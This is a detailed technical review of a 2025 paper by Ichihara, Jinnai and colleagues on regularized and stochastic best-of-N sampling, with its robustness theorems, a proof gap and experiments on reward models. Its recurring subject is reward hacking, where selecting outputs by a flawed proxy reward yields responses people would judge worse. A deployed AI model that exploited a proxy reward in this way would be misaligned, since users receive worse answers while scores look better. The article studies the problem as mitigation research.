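# Stochastic regularized best-of-N sampling: the 2025 evaluation by Yuki Ichihara, Yuu Jinnai and colleagues

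## Best-of-N sampling, reward hacking and the 2024 regularized method

Stochastic regularized best-of-N sampling chooses one response from several that a language model has produced for the same prompt. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* to explain why an earlier, non-random version worked, and compared both versions with simpler methods. The two stochastic methods have a worst-case guarantee, but in the experiments one did worse than plain best-of-N sampling in every test and the other roughly tied with it. A simple penalty on short responses matched or beat plain best-of-N sampling in nearly every test.

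Yuki Ichihara was at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Five co-authors, including Yuu Jinnai, worked at the Tokyo company CyberAgent, and the seventh author, Eiji Uchibe, worked at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International. Ichihara and colleagues published the paper in Transactions on Machine Learning Research. It follows up on *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024), in which four of the CyberAgent researchers introduced the earlier method.

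### How best-of-N sampling works and how it fails

In best-of-N sampling (BoN), a language model, called the reference model, generates N responses to a prompt x. A reward model, usually trained on human judgments about which of two responses is better, then gives each response y a score R(x, y), and BoN returns the response with the highest score. BoN doesn't require retraining the language model, so it works even when the model's weights are closed, and only the reward model needs an update when preferences change. Its drawback is that every prompt requires N generations.

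The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. To find out how good the chosen responses are, researchers score them again with a more trusted model, the gold reward model, which stands in for human judgment. Reward hacking, or overoptimization, happens when raising the proxy score leads to responses that people would judge worse.

BoN strongly favors the responses that the proxy scores highest. If a response outscores a share F of the reference model's responses, and ties are rare, BoN multiplies its probability by N × F^(N−1). With N = 128, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 36 times as likely, and a median response is almost never selected. The proxy's errors on top-scoring responses therefore matter far more than its errors on other responses.

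In an invented example, 79% of a model's responses to a prompt are ordinary, and both the proxy and gold reward models score them 5. Another 20% are good, and both models score them 7. The last 1% are confident nonsense, which the proxy scores 9 and the gold model scores 2. BoN returns nonsense whenever the sample contains any.

| N | Chance that BoN returns nonsense | Mean proxy score | Mean gold score |
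|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 32 | 28% | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 128 | 72% | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The proxy score improves steadily as N grows. The extra samples mostly turn up good responses at first but nonsense later, and at N = 128 a single random draw would be better for the user.

### The evidence for decline

Real systems show the same curve. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models to simulate human annotators, and flipped a quarter of the simulated judgments at random to imitate human inconsistency. With that much label noise, Ichihara and colleagues report, BoN got worse once N passed 16. The noise mattered because a single GPT-4 annotator was so consistent that a reward model could imitate it too easily, even though it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another (65% against 66%). Dubois and colleagues found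 that overoptimization looked unrealistic with that annotator.

Jinnai and colleagues got a similar curve with small training sets. In an appendix, they report training one-billion-parameter proxies on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons and judging the results with a larger gold model trained on all 9,600. Performance rose with N up to a point, then fell. The proxies were poor, with average rank correlations with the gold model of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 respectively (1 means the same ordering of responses, 0 no relation).

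Those reward models are old and weak, but the problem has not gone away. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (October 2026), Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues tested BoN on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The gold standard is whether the final answer is correct, so the standard itself is not in doubt. They stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 test problems from three small language models. With the weaker of two reward models, the proxy score kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell. Going from N = 1 to N = 256 changed accuracy by +4.2 percentage points for Gemma-2-2B, −0.5 for Llama-3.2-3B and −1.5 for Qwen3.5-4B. With the better reward model, the same step gained about 24, 16 and 3 points. The two reward models are similar in size (1.4 and 1.7 billion parameters), so whether a large N hurts depends on the particular reward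 model and language model, and the proxy score doesn't show whether it does.

Schweisthal and colleagues leave BoN unchanged and try to choose a good N. They assume a log with one response and one true reward per prompt, and use it to estimate how well BoN would perform at each N. This normally requires the probability of each response under the language model, which commercial interfaces often withhold. They instead use the multiplier given above, which depends only on a response's rank among other samples. They then select the N with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. For Qwen with the weaker reward model, where N = 1 is the best choice, selecting the N with the highest estimate did harm in 73% of repetitions, compared with 14% when using the lower bound. The estimates are less reliable at large N. At N = 256, the 3,973 logged prompts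 provide about as much information as 25 would.

The oldest defence against reward hacking is to use a smaller N, but Jinnai and colleagues object that this also discards good responses. In the invented example, the best N gives a mean gold score of 6.3, although a sample of 128 almost certainly contains a response that scores 7. They instead keep all N samples and change the quantity they maximize.

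### Two penalties for straying from the usual output

When developers fine-tune a language model against a reward model, they commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, this is the sum of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all responses y. Jinnai and colleagues adapted this penalty from training to BoN, with a weight β (beta).

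BoN returns a single response, so P puts all its probability on that y and the sum shrinks to one term, log(1/π(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to y. Subtracting this is the same as adding the log-probability. The resulting method, RBoN-KL, picks the response that maximizes

R(x, y) + β log π(y|x).

At β = 0, the method is plain BoN. When β is large enough, differences in log-probability outweigh differences in reward, and the method returns the most probable of the N responses.

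The weakness of KL divergence is that it ignores what responses mean. It treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as no more alike than any other two responses. Suppose a model agrees to a request 60% of the time, in ten wordings with 6% each, and refuses 10% of the time in one wording. The refusal is then the most probable single response, even though the model usually agrees.

The Wasserstein distance repairs this by bringing in a distance between responses. It is the least cost of moving probability from one distribution to another, where cost means the amount moved times how far it travels. Here, too, the single response makes things easy. All the probability sits on y, so there is only one way to spread it over the model's outputs, and the cost is the average distance from y to those outputs. Nobody can compute that average over every possible response, so Jinnai and colleagues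 take it over the N samples they already have. RBoN-WD picks the response that maximizes

R(x, y) − β × (1/N) Σ C(y, y′),

where the sum runs over all N samples y′. The distance C(y, y′) is one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The two ways of saying yes are near neighbours in that space.

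For very large β the reward again drops out, and the method selects the response with the smallest average distance to the others. This is the response with the highest average similarity, so the rule is the same as in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a method with a long history in machine translation. Jinnai and colleagues saw this as a reason to expect less trouble with tuning, because MBR decoding is a decent way to choose a response even without a reward model, and more reliable than choosing the most probable response, so an overly large β does limited damage.

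In the earlier example, the nonsense had a proxy score of 9 and the good response had 7. If their average distances to the other samples are 0.6 and 0.3, the good response wins once β exceeds about 6.7. If an ordinary response with a score of 5 has an average distance of 0.25, it overtakes the good one when β passes 40. Between those values, the penalty leads to the good response being selected. This works only if the nonsense is unusual. If the proxy gave too high a score to something the reference model does all the time, such as padding its responses with pleasantries, the penalty would give no protection and could make the problem worse.

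To check whether the penalty measures closeness to the model's usual output, Jinnai and colleagues reduced the embeddings of AlpacaFarm responses to their ten principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and measured each response's distance from the centre of the samples. The MBR score had a correlation of −0.85 with that distance, so responses near the centre tend to score high. Log-probability had a correlation of only 0.08. The comparison somewhat favours the MBR score, because both it and the centre are computed from sentence embeddings, while log-probability is not. Still, if "close to the usual output" means close in meaning, log-probability hardly tracks it, which is a problem for RBoN-KL.

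### What the 2024 experiments found

Jinnai and colleagues first tested the methods on the 805 evaluation instructions of AlpacaFarm, and later added the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf, a human preference dataset from Anthropic. Two language models, Mistral 7B and the smaller Dolly, generated the responses, with N up to 128, and every method chose from the same samples. In one set of tests, the researchers rotated several public reward models through the proxy and gold roles.

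RBoN-WD beat BoN in most pairings of proxy and gold reward models. The exception was SHP-Large and SHP-XL, which were trained on the same data and had a rank correlation of 0.66. With one as proxy and the other as gold, the best β was close to zero and the penalty brought little or no benefit. With two other gold models, whose correlations with SHP-Large were only 0.29 and 0.20, the best β was between 0.1 and 1. In a further test with proxies trained on AlpacaFarm, RBoN-WD and BoN performed equally well when the proxy had learned from 4,000 comparisons with the same labels as the gold model. The method therefore helps most when the proxy is poor and is likely to add little when the reward model is already good.

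This also means that no single value of β suits every case, because the best value depends on how inaccurate the proxy is. Tuning β seems to require few examples, since Jinnai and colleagues varied the number from 10 to 1,000 and RBoN-WD beat BoN even with 10. The method also adds little computation. In their timing with N = 128, generating the samples took 134 seconds and computing the similarities took 2 seconds.

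RBoN-KL did worse. The first version of the paper reports that it could beat BoN with a well-chosen β when the proxy and gold rewards disagreed, but that its performance was sensitive to β. The final version describes RBoN-KL's improvement over BoN as marginal.

Jinnai and colleagues also used RBoN-WD to produce training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For each instruction, they sampled 128 responses and paired RBoN-WD's choice, as the preferred response, with the one that had the lowest proxy score, as the rejected response. With a moderate β, models trained on these pairs did better than models trained on pairs from plain BoN. Grading by GPT-4o on 300 prompts per dataset gave the same overall result. This check is useful because the main results rely on reward models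 to score responses selected using other reward models.

### One method under two names

The work exists in several versions, which use different names for the same method. It first appeared as a preprint in April 2024, and a workshop at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it under the same title. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues published the final version in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, under a new title that begins *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective*. They renamed RBoN-WD as MBR-BoN and moved RBoN-KL to an appendix. Ichihara and colleagues cite the workshop paper and keep the older names.

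The NAACL version presents a derivation and experiments to support the claim that the MBR score measures closeness to the reference model's usual output. This does not explain why closeness should protect against an unknown error in the reward. Ichihara and colleagues describe the 2024 penalty as a heuristic that came with no analysis of why it improves on BoN.

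## What the robustness theorems prove

Ichihara and colleagues explain the penalties as insurance against errors in the proxy reward. Both theorems involve an opponent who sees how a method chooses its responses and then picks the proxy's errors, within fixed limits, to do the most harm. They show that maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty amounts to doing as well as possible against this opponent, and that the type of penalty determines the limits. If the proxy's real errors stay within those limits, the expected true reward can't fall below the worst case.

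### Why the choice becomes random

The 2024 methods pick one of the N responses, while the stochastic versions, SRBoN-KL and SRBoN-WD, assign a probability to each response and then draw one. They choose the probabilities that maximize the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence or Wasserstein distance between those probabilities and the reference model's.

The change is needed because the theorems rely on convex duality, a technique that rewrites a penalty as the most harm an opponent could do. This technique requires a set of options that includes every mixture of its members. A list of N single responses doesn't meet that requirement, so the theorems use the set of all probability distributions over the N responses. Ichihara and colleagues therefore say that their guarantees don't apply directly to the deterministic methods, although they think the analysis helps to explain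 why those methods worked.

Randomness is also a sensible defence in this game, because if a method always returns the same response, the opponent can put all of the error on that response.

### The KL theorem

Let p(y) be the probability that the method returns response y, and π(y) the reference model's probability for it. Let e(y) be the proxy's error, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward, so that a positive error is an overrating. SRBoN-KL chooses the p that maximizes

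Σ p(y) R(y) − β KL(p‖π).

According to Theorem 3.1, the same p maximizes the worst-case expected true reward, Σ p(y) (R(y) − e(y)), when the opponent may choose any errors that satisfy

Σ π(y) exp(e(y)/β) ≤ 1.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues had already proved this result for reinforcement learning, where an agent makes a series of decisions, in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022). Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a large β means a weak penalty in their paper rather than a strong one. They built on a 2014 paper by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee, which treated a single decision, as in BoN, but did not describe the set of allowed errors. Ichihara and colleagues credit the theorem to Brekelmans and colleagues and present its application to BoN as their own contribution.

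For any allowed errors e(y), let q(y) = π(y) exp(e(y)/β), which sums to at most 1. The average error under p is then β KL(p‖π) − β KL(p‖q). Since KL(p‖q) can't be negative, the errors lower the method's average reward by at most β KL(p‖π), which is the penalty. They reach this bound when q equals p, so the worst errors are β log(p(y)/π(y)).

The limit on errors is looser for rare responses. The proxy can overrate a response y by at most β log(1/π(y)), or about 4.9β when there are 128 equally likely responses. Because the exponential function is convex, the average error under π also can't be positive, so the proxy can overrate some responses only if it underrates others.

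The best p has a simple form, which Brekelmans and colleagues derive in their own notation:

p(y) is proportional to π(y) exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose there are three equally likely responses with proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1.

| Proxy reward | Probability of return | Worst-case error | Proxy reward minus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.691 | 1.309 |
| 1 | 0.245 | −0.309 | 1.309 |
| 0 | 0.090 | −1.309 | 1.309 |

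The opponent lowers the best response's reward and raises the other two until all three are worth the same. Shifting probability from one response to another then can't improve the method's result. Brekelmans and colleagues call this property indifference, and it is familiar from equilibria in game theory. The floor is 1.309, compared with an expected proxy reward of 1.575. The floor applies to the average over the random draw, so an individual response can be worse.

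The calculation above works for any p, including one that puts all its probability on a single response, so part of the guarantee also applies to RBoN-KL. In the example, RBoN-KL returns the response with reward 2, and the proxy can overrate that response by at most log 3, or 1.099. The resulting floor of 0.901 is the highest for any single response, but it is lower than the 1.309 available to a method that randomizes.

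Ichihara and colleagues then restate the theorem in a chain of equations. The last line appears to be wrong, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. That line replaces the worst-case expected reward with the worst case of the whole objective, including the penalty. The worst-case expected reward already contains the penalty, so this subtracts it twice and gives the best distribution for 2β instead of β. In the example, the probabilities would be 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

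### SRBoN-KL counts the model's probability twice

The theorem holds for any reference distribution π over the N samples. Two natural choices are the uniform distribution, which gives each sample weight 1/N as in RBoN-WD, and the probability that the language model assigns to each response. Ichihara and colleagues use the language model's probability when they discuss SRBoN-KL's results.

This choice counts each response's probability twice. Probable responses are already more likely to be among the N samples drawn from the language model, and SRBoN-KL then multiplies by the probability again. When N is large, its chance of returning a response y is roughly proportional to π(y)² exp(R(y)/β) instead of the theoretical π(y) exp(R(y)/β). Equal weights would avoid the problem, because the method would then choose among the samples in proportion to exp(R(y)/β), a rule that later researchers study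 as soft best-of-N.

The extra factor is very large for long texts, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Two responses of up to 256 tokens, the limit in the experiments, can easily differ by 100 in log-probability. At β = 20, the largest value in the main experiments, that gap outweighs any difference in reward below 2,000. The set of errors that the guarantee covers is also oddly lopsided. If one response holds nearly all the probability and another is 100 lower in log-probability, the proxy may overrate the second by up to 2,000 points but the first by almost nothing.

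By the same formula, SRBoN-KL becomes plain BoN as β approaches zero. As β grows, it approaches a random draw from the samples weighted by π, which in practice usually returns the most probable one. If the samples were weighted equally, it would approach a uniform random draw.

SRBoN-KL clearly lost to BoN in the experiments, which is puzzling because a small enough β should give nearly the same choices as BoN, and so nearly a tie. Ichihara and colleagues tuned β separately for each of 15 combinations of dataset and proxy, and chose 20 for SRBoN-KL in 11 of them.

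### The Wasserstein theorem

SRBoN-WD replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance. Theorem 3.2, which Ichihara and colleagues prove in an appendix, limits the errors in a different way. For every pair of responses,

|e(y) − e(y′)| ≤ β C(y, y′),

where C is the distance between them. The proxy's error may therefore change only gradually from one response to a similar one. If two responses are paraphrases, the proxy must make nearly the same mistake on both. This condition doesn't involve the model's probabilities at all, and Ichihara and colleagues suggest that this may be why SRBoN-WD did better than SRBoN-KL.

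The quantity that SRBoN-WD maximizes in the worst case is

Σ p(y) (R(y) − e(y)) + Σ π(y) e(y).

Ichihara and colleagues explain the second sum as a way to discourage huge errors, but it also lets the theorem give a lower bound on the improvement over random sampling. Subtracting the average proxy reward under π, which doesn't depend on p, turns the whole expression into the method's expected true reward minus that of a random draw from π. An error that raises every score by the same amount makes no difference, as it should, because it can't mislead a method that only compares responses.

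The formula also leads to a simple procedure that the paper doesn't describe. The Wasserstein distance measures the cost of moving probability from π to p, and SRBoN-WD is free to choose p. It can therefore decide separately where to send the probability that starts on each response. With equal weights on the samples, this means drawing one of the N responses at random and then moving to the response with the highest value of

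reward − β × distance from the one drawn.

The drawn response is itself an option, at distance zero.

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1.5 and 1. A is 0.8 away from both B and C, which are 0.1 apart.

| β | If A is drawn | If B is drawn | If C is drawn | SRBoN-WD returns | RBoN-WD returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | A | A | A always | A |
| 3 | A | B | B | A one third, B two thirds | B |
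| 10 | A | B | C | each one third | B |

At β = 0.5, moving from B to A adds 0.5 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.4, so the move is worthwhile. At β = 3, the penalty for the same move is 2.4, and only the short step from C to B is still worthwhile. Above β = 5, no move is worthwhile and SRBoN-WD is random sampling.

When β is very large, the deterministic RBoN-WD still falls back on MBR decoding, but the stochastic SRBoN-WD ends up using neither the rewards nor the similarities.

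In return, SRBoN-WD has a better worst case than RBoN-WD. At β = 3, its expected true reward is at least 0.07 higher than that of a random draw for every allowed error. RBoN-WD returns B, which can be as much as 0.9 worse than a random draw. This happens if the proxy is right about B but underrates A by 2.4 and C by 0.3. More generally, SRBoN-WD can always choose p equal to π, so its guaranteed improvement over a random draw is never negative.

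### A gap in the Wasserstein proof

The proof of Theorem 3.2 uses a standard result about the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. This distance equals the largest possible difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, provided that the function's values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between those points. The proof applies this result with the proxy's error as the function.

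This result requires the triangle inequality, which says that going between two points by way of a third can't be shorter than going directly. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) states the result only for true distances, and uses the triangle inequality to show that the best function obeys the limit. The proof in *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) also depends on it. Ichihara and colleagues begin this step by assuming that the function obeys the limit, and never show that the best one does.

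The equality may fail for the paper's measure of distance, one minus the cosine similarity, because this measure can violate the triangle inequality. For example, if three responses have embeddings that point in directions of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance is 0.293 from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but 1 from the first to the third. Moving all the probability from the first response to the third therefore gives a transport distance of 1. A function that can change by at most 0.293 at each step can differ by at most 0.586 between the first and third responses, so the two sides of the equality are 1 and 0.586.

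The gap can change which distribution is best. Suppose the three responses have rewards of 0, 0 and 0.8, and β is 1. If SRBoN-WD draws the first response, it keeps it, because moving to the third gains 0.8 in reward but incurs a penalty of 1. It returns the first response one time in three and the third response otherwise, which guarantees an improvement of 0.17 over a random draw. Always returning the third response would guarantee 0.24, so SRBoN-WD doesn't maximize the worst case here, contrary to the theorem.

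The floor that SRBoN-WD calculates is still valid, but it is too cautious, because cosine distance can only overstate the damage an allowed error might do. The theorem is also easy to repair. The proof works if C is either the angle between two embeddings or the square root of the cosine distance, since both obey the triangle inequality (for the angle, 45 + 45 = 90 in the example). Either choice would change the cost of every move, though, so the method would no longer be the one tested in the experiments, which used the cosine distance.

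### Whether real errors satisfy the conditions

Both floors are guaranteed only if the proxy's errors lie in the allowed set. Ichihara and colleagues say they did not check this, and suggest that errors outside the set may be one reason for SRBoN-KL's poor results. They chose β by its win rate on a development set, without measuring the errors, so a well-tuned β is not evidence that the condition holds.

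The earlier example of confident nonsense shows how hard the conditions are to meet. The proxy scores 99% of the responses correctly and overrates the other 1% by 7 points. This error is outside the KL theorem's set for every value of β, because the proxy overrates some responses and underrates none. When the sum in the condition exceeds 1, the same formulas give a weaker floor, lower by β times the logarithm of the sum. At β = 2, with π equal to the true shares of each kind of response, the floor drops by about 0.6. But nobody can calculate this drop without already knowing the errors.

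The Wasserstein theorem can cover the example, but only with a large β. If the nonsense is at a distance of 0.6 from every other response, an error of 7 points requires β to be at least 11.7. With a β that large, SRBoN-WD moves from an ordinary response with a score of 5 to a good one with a score of 7 only if the two are within 0.17 of each other. If it draws the nonsense, it stays there. Protecting against an error of this size therefore brings the method close to random sampling and loses most of what the reward model could contribute.

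## What the experiments found

Ichihara and colleagues tested the methods with real reward models, whose errors may exceed the theorems' limits. Two methods performed best: the deterministic RBoN-WD from 2024 and RBoN-L, a new method with a length penalty that neither theorem covers.

### How the tests worked

Ichihara and colleagues used Mistral 7B SFT, a version of Mistral trained on example conversations, to generate 128 responses of up to 256 tokens for each prompt. The test prompts were the 805 AlpacaFarm instructions and 1,000 prompts each from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf.

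The researchers used five reward models in turn as the proxy: OASST, SHP-Large, SHP-XL, PairRM and RM-Mistral-7B. The gold model was always Eurus-RM-7B, an open model that does well on RewardBench, a benchmark that compares reward models with human preferences. For each dataset and proxy, the researchers tried values of β from 0.0001 to 20 on 1,000 training prompts, then used the best value on the test prompts.

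The table gives win rates against BoN in percent, so 50 means a method did as well as BoN. Correlation means the rank correlation between the proxy and gold scores. Win rates are comparable only within a row, because the responses BoN selects change with the proxy.

| Dataset and proxy | Correlation | Random | MBR | RBoN-WD | RBoN-L | SRBoN-WD | RBoN-KL | SRBoN-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
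| **AlpacaFarm** | | | | | | | | |
| OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 | 12.6 |
| SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 26.4 | 20.9 |
| SHP-XL | 0.35 | 29.4 | 40.8 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 26.2 | 18.7 |
| PairRM | 0.33 | 27.1 | 39.1 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 28.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 4.7 |
| **Harmlessness** | | | | | | | | |
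| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 20.5 |
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 46.9 | 42.3 |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 30.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 49.9 | 47.4 | 5.5 |
| **Helpfulness** | | | | | | | | |
| OASST | 0.39 | 23.6 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 44.9 | 13.4 |
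| SHP-Large | 0.38 | 23.7 | 39.2 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| SHP-XL | 0.50 | 15.1 | 33.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 13.9 | 11.8 |
| PairRM | 0.34 | 23.3 | 40.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.4 |

### The penalty helps when the proxy is very poor

RBoN-WD's large gains were in two settings, harmlessness with SHP-Large and with SHP-XL, where the proxy's scores hardly agree with the gold model's. With SHP-Large, a random draw beat BoN 52.7% of the time, and RBoN-WD beat it 62.2% of the time. MBR decoding, which uses no reward model, achieved much of the same improvement, beating BoN 57.4% of the time.

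At the high end of the correlation range, RM-Mistral-7B has correlations of 0.60 to 0.75, and RBoN-WD scored 49.9 with it on all three datasets. This agrees with the 2024 finding that the penalty adds little to a good reward model. But the benefit is already small at correlations between 0.29 and 0.50, where RBoN-WD's scores range from 49.0 to 52.5 with no clear trend. RBoN-WD averages 51.8 over all 15 settings, and 50.6 without the two SHP results on harmlessness.

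The choice of reward model matters far more than the choice of penalty. A random response beat best-of-N's choice at most 7.1% of the time when RM-Mistral-7B was the proxy reward model, compared with 15% to 53% of the time for the other proxies. Switching to a better reward model, where possible, is therefore a better first step than changing the penalty.

Most of the win rates also differ from 50% by little compared with the sampling error. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is at most about 3.5 points. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is at most about 3.1 points. Outside the two SHP rows on harmlessness, no improvement over BoN is as large as these margins.

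These margins are upper limits, because when a method picks the same response as BoN, the prompt counts as a tie and adds no noise. If a method differed from BoN on only one in ten AlpacaFarm prompts, the standard error would be about 0.6 points. Ichihara and colleagues don't report how often the methods pick the same response as BoN, so it is hard to say whether a score like 52.5 is a real improvement.

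### SRBoN-WD is mostly BoN

SRBoN-WD averaged 50.0, with all its scores between 49.5 and 51.2, probably because of how it was tuned. Cosine distance is never more than 2, so at β = 0.0001 the penalty for moving from the randomly drawn response to any other is at most 0.0002 in reward. Nearly every draw therefore ends at the response with the highest reward, which is the one BoN selects.

The tuned β was 0.005 or less in 9 of the 15 settings. At such values the guarantee covers only very small differences in proxy error between responses. With β = 0.0001, the errors for any two responses can differ by at most 0.0002. A larger β would cover larger differences, but performance fell as β rose, as one would expect, because raising β brings the method closer to random sampling.

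SRBoN-WD performed comparably to RBoN-WD in most rows, but in the two where the penalty makes a real difference, it scored 51.2 and 49.8, against 62.2 and 57.1 for RBoN-WD. Ichihara and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, which is not a fair description of those two rows.

### The SRBoN-KL results don't fit the formula

SRBoN-KL averaged 19.3 and did worse than random sampling in 10 of the 15 settings. RBoN-KL averaged 40.7 but never beat BoN. Tuning chose the smallest candidate β for RBoN-KL, 0.0001, in every setting. The candidates did not include zero, which would have scored 50 by definition.

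Even a weight of β = 0.0001 was too large with the SHP proxies, where RBoN-KL lost to random sampling in all six settings. At that weight, a gap of 100 in log-probability changes a response's total score by only 0.01, but the best SHP scores are presumably close enough together for that to change which response is chosen.

Ichihara and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak results, besides errors outside the theorem's limits. The language model's probabilities correlate only weakly with quality as the gold model measures it (−0.22 on AlpacaFarm, 0.09 on harmlessness and −0.10 on helpfulness). A response's probability correlates much more strongly with its length (between −0.85 and −0.92), so in practice a KL penalty favours short responses.

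This explains why a large β does harm, but not why SRBoN-KL failed at small β. Under the formula given earlier, SRBoN-KL is always most likely to choose the response that RBoN-KL would return. At β = 0.0001, a lead of 0.001 in RBoN-KL's objective makes that response about 22,000 times as likely as the runner-up. The two methods should therefore agree on nearly every prompt, at least with proxies whose top scores are not very close.

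On AlpacaFarm with OASST, RBoN-KL scored 47.7 at β = 0.0001, while SRBoN-KL scored 12.6 at its tuned β of 20. SRBoN-KL should have scored about the same as RBoN-KL at β = 0.0001, and tuning should have found that value. On helpfulness with RM-Mistral-7B the gap is wider, 50.0 against 1.4. A mistake in choosing β can't fully explain these gaps, because Ichihara and colleagues report that SRBoN-KL did poorly across the entire β range. They suggest that values above 20 might work better, but under the formula a larger β only moves the method closer to returning the most probable response.

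The code may have used Brekelmans and colleagues' inverse definition of β. The reward would then count most at β = 20, which would fit both the tuned values and the suggestion to try higher values. Alternatively, the calculation may have overflowed, because with β = 0.0001 a reward of 1 requires computing e^10,000, and standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent numbers above about e^709. In either case, the table would not show how the method in the theorem performs.

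Neither explanation has been confirmed. Ichihara and colleagues promised to release their code on acceptance, but *Regularized Best-of-N*, CyberAgentAILab's public repository for the 2024 paper, has instructions only for RBoN-WD and RBoN-KL. Until someone reruns the experiment, the SRBoN-KL column is weak evidence against the method.

### RBoN-L rewards longer responses

RBoN-L needs neither embeddings nor probabilities. It returns the response that maximizes

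R(x, y) − β/|y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens. At β = 20, the penalty is 0.4 for a response of 50 tokens, 0.1 for 200 tokens and 0.08 for the maximum of 256. It therefore counts heavily against very short responses and hardly distinguishes between two long ones.

Ichihara and colleagues introduced RBoN-L to counteract the language model's tendency to give short responses a higher probability. That tendency is a problem for the KL methods, but BoN selects responses without using their probabilities. RBoN-L therefore differs from BoN only in favoring longer responses.

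The derivation also shows that RBoN-L isn't a proximity penalty. It starts with a reference distribution over the N responses in which each one's probability is inversely proportional to its length, so short responses get the most. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. For a method that always returns the response y, the distance to the reference distribution is one minus the probability that the distribution gives to y. RBoN-L adds β times this distance to the reward, whereas RBoN-KL and RBoN-WD subtract theirs. RBoN-L therefore rewards a response for being far from the reference distribution.

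The two robustness theorems don't apply to RBoN-L either. In terms of the game against an opponent, RBoN-L assumes a single, known error, in which the proxy overrates every response by exactly β/|y|. It offers no protection if the error is in a different direction.

RBoN-L improved modestly on BoN, winning in 12 settings, tying in 2 and losing in 1, with an average of 51.3. The paper claims "no instances of underperformance", but RBoN-L scored 49.9 on helpfulness with SHP-Large, a loss far too small to matter. The consistency is more impressive than any single score, but the settings share the same responses and gold model, so they are not 15 independent confirmations. Ichihara and colleagues also found that RBoN-L was less sensitive to β than the KL methods and gave good results over a wide range of β values.

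### Whether the gain is only a taste for length

If Eurus-RM-7B gives higher scores to long responses regardless of quality, RBoN-L could score higher without choosing better responses. Ichihara and colleagues measured the correlation between the gold score and response length. Over all 128 responses, the average correlation was weak, between 0.07 and 0.11. Among the five responses that OASST scored highest, it was between 0.24 and 0.28, and RBoN-L gained 2.0 to 2.7 points with OASST. Among the five that SHP-Large scored highest on helpfulness, it was −0.04, and RBoN-L had its only loss in that setting.

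Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues conclude that gains are larger when the correlation is stronger, with PairRM as an exception. They suspected that β had been too small for PairRM's scores and reran RBoN-L with values up to 5,000. A more awkward exception is that RBoN-L's two largest gains, on harmlessness with the SHP proxies, came with correlations of only 0.10 and 0.13 among the top five. Perhaps these proxies were so poor that overruling them for almost any reason improved the results.

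Other research shows that the gold model, Eurus-RM-7B, gives longer answers higher scores. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked GPT-4 for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same questions and scored them with ten reward models. Eurus-RM-7B's average scores were 1.82 for concise answers, 3.56 for ordinary ones and 3.99 for detailed ones, and the other nine models ranked the three types in the same order. Eurus-RM-7B's scores rose more from concise to ordinary than from ordinary to detailed, and RBoN-L's penalty has a similar shape.

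The OASST proxy also tends to favour longer responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured a rank correlation of 0.61 between its scores and response length on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark. That figure pools responses to different prompts, so the correlation among responses to one prompt may be much weaker. Still, it suggests that RBoN-L probably helped OASST by pushing further towards the longer answers that OASST and the gold model already favoured, rather than by correcting a bias towards short ones.

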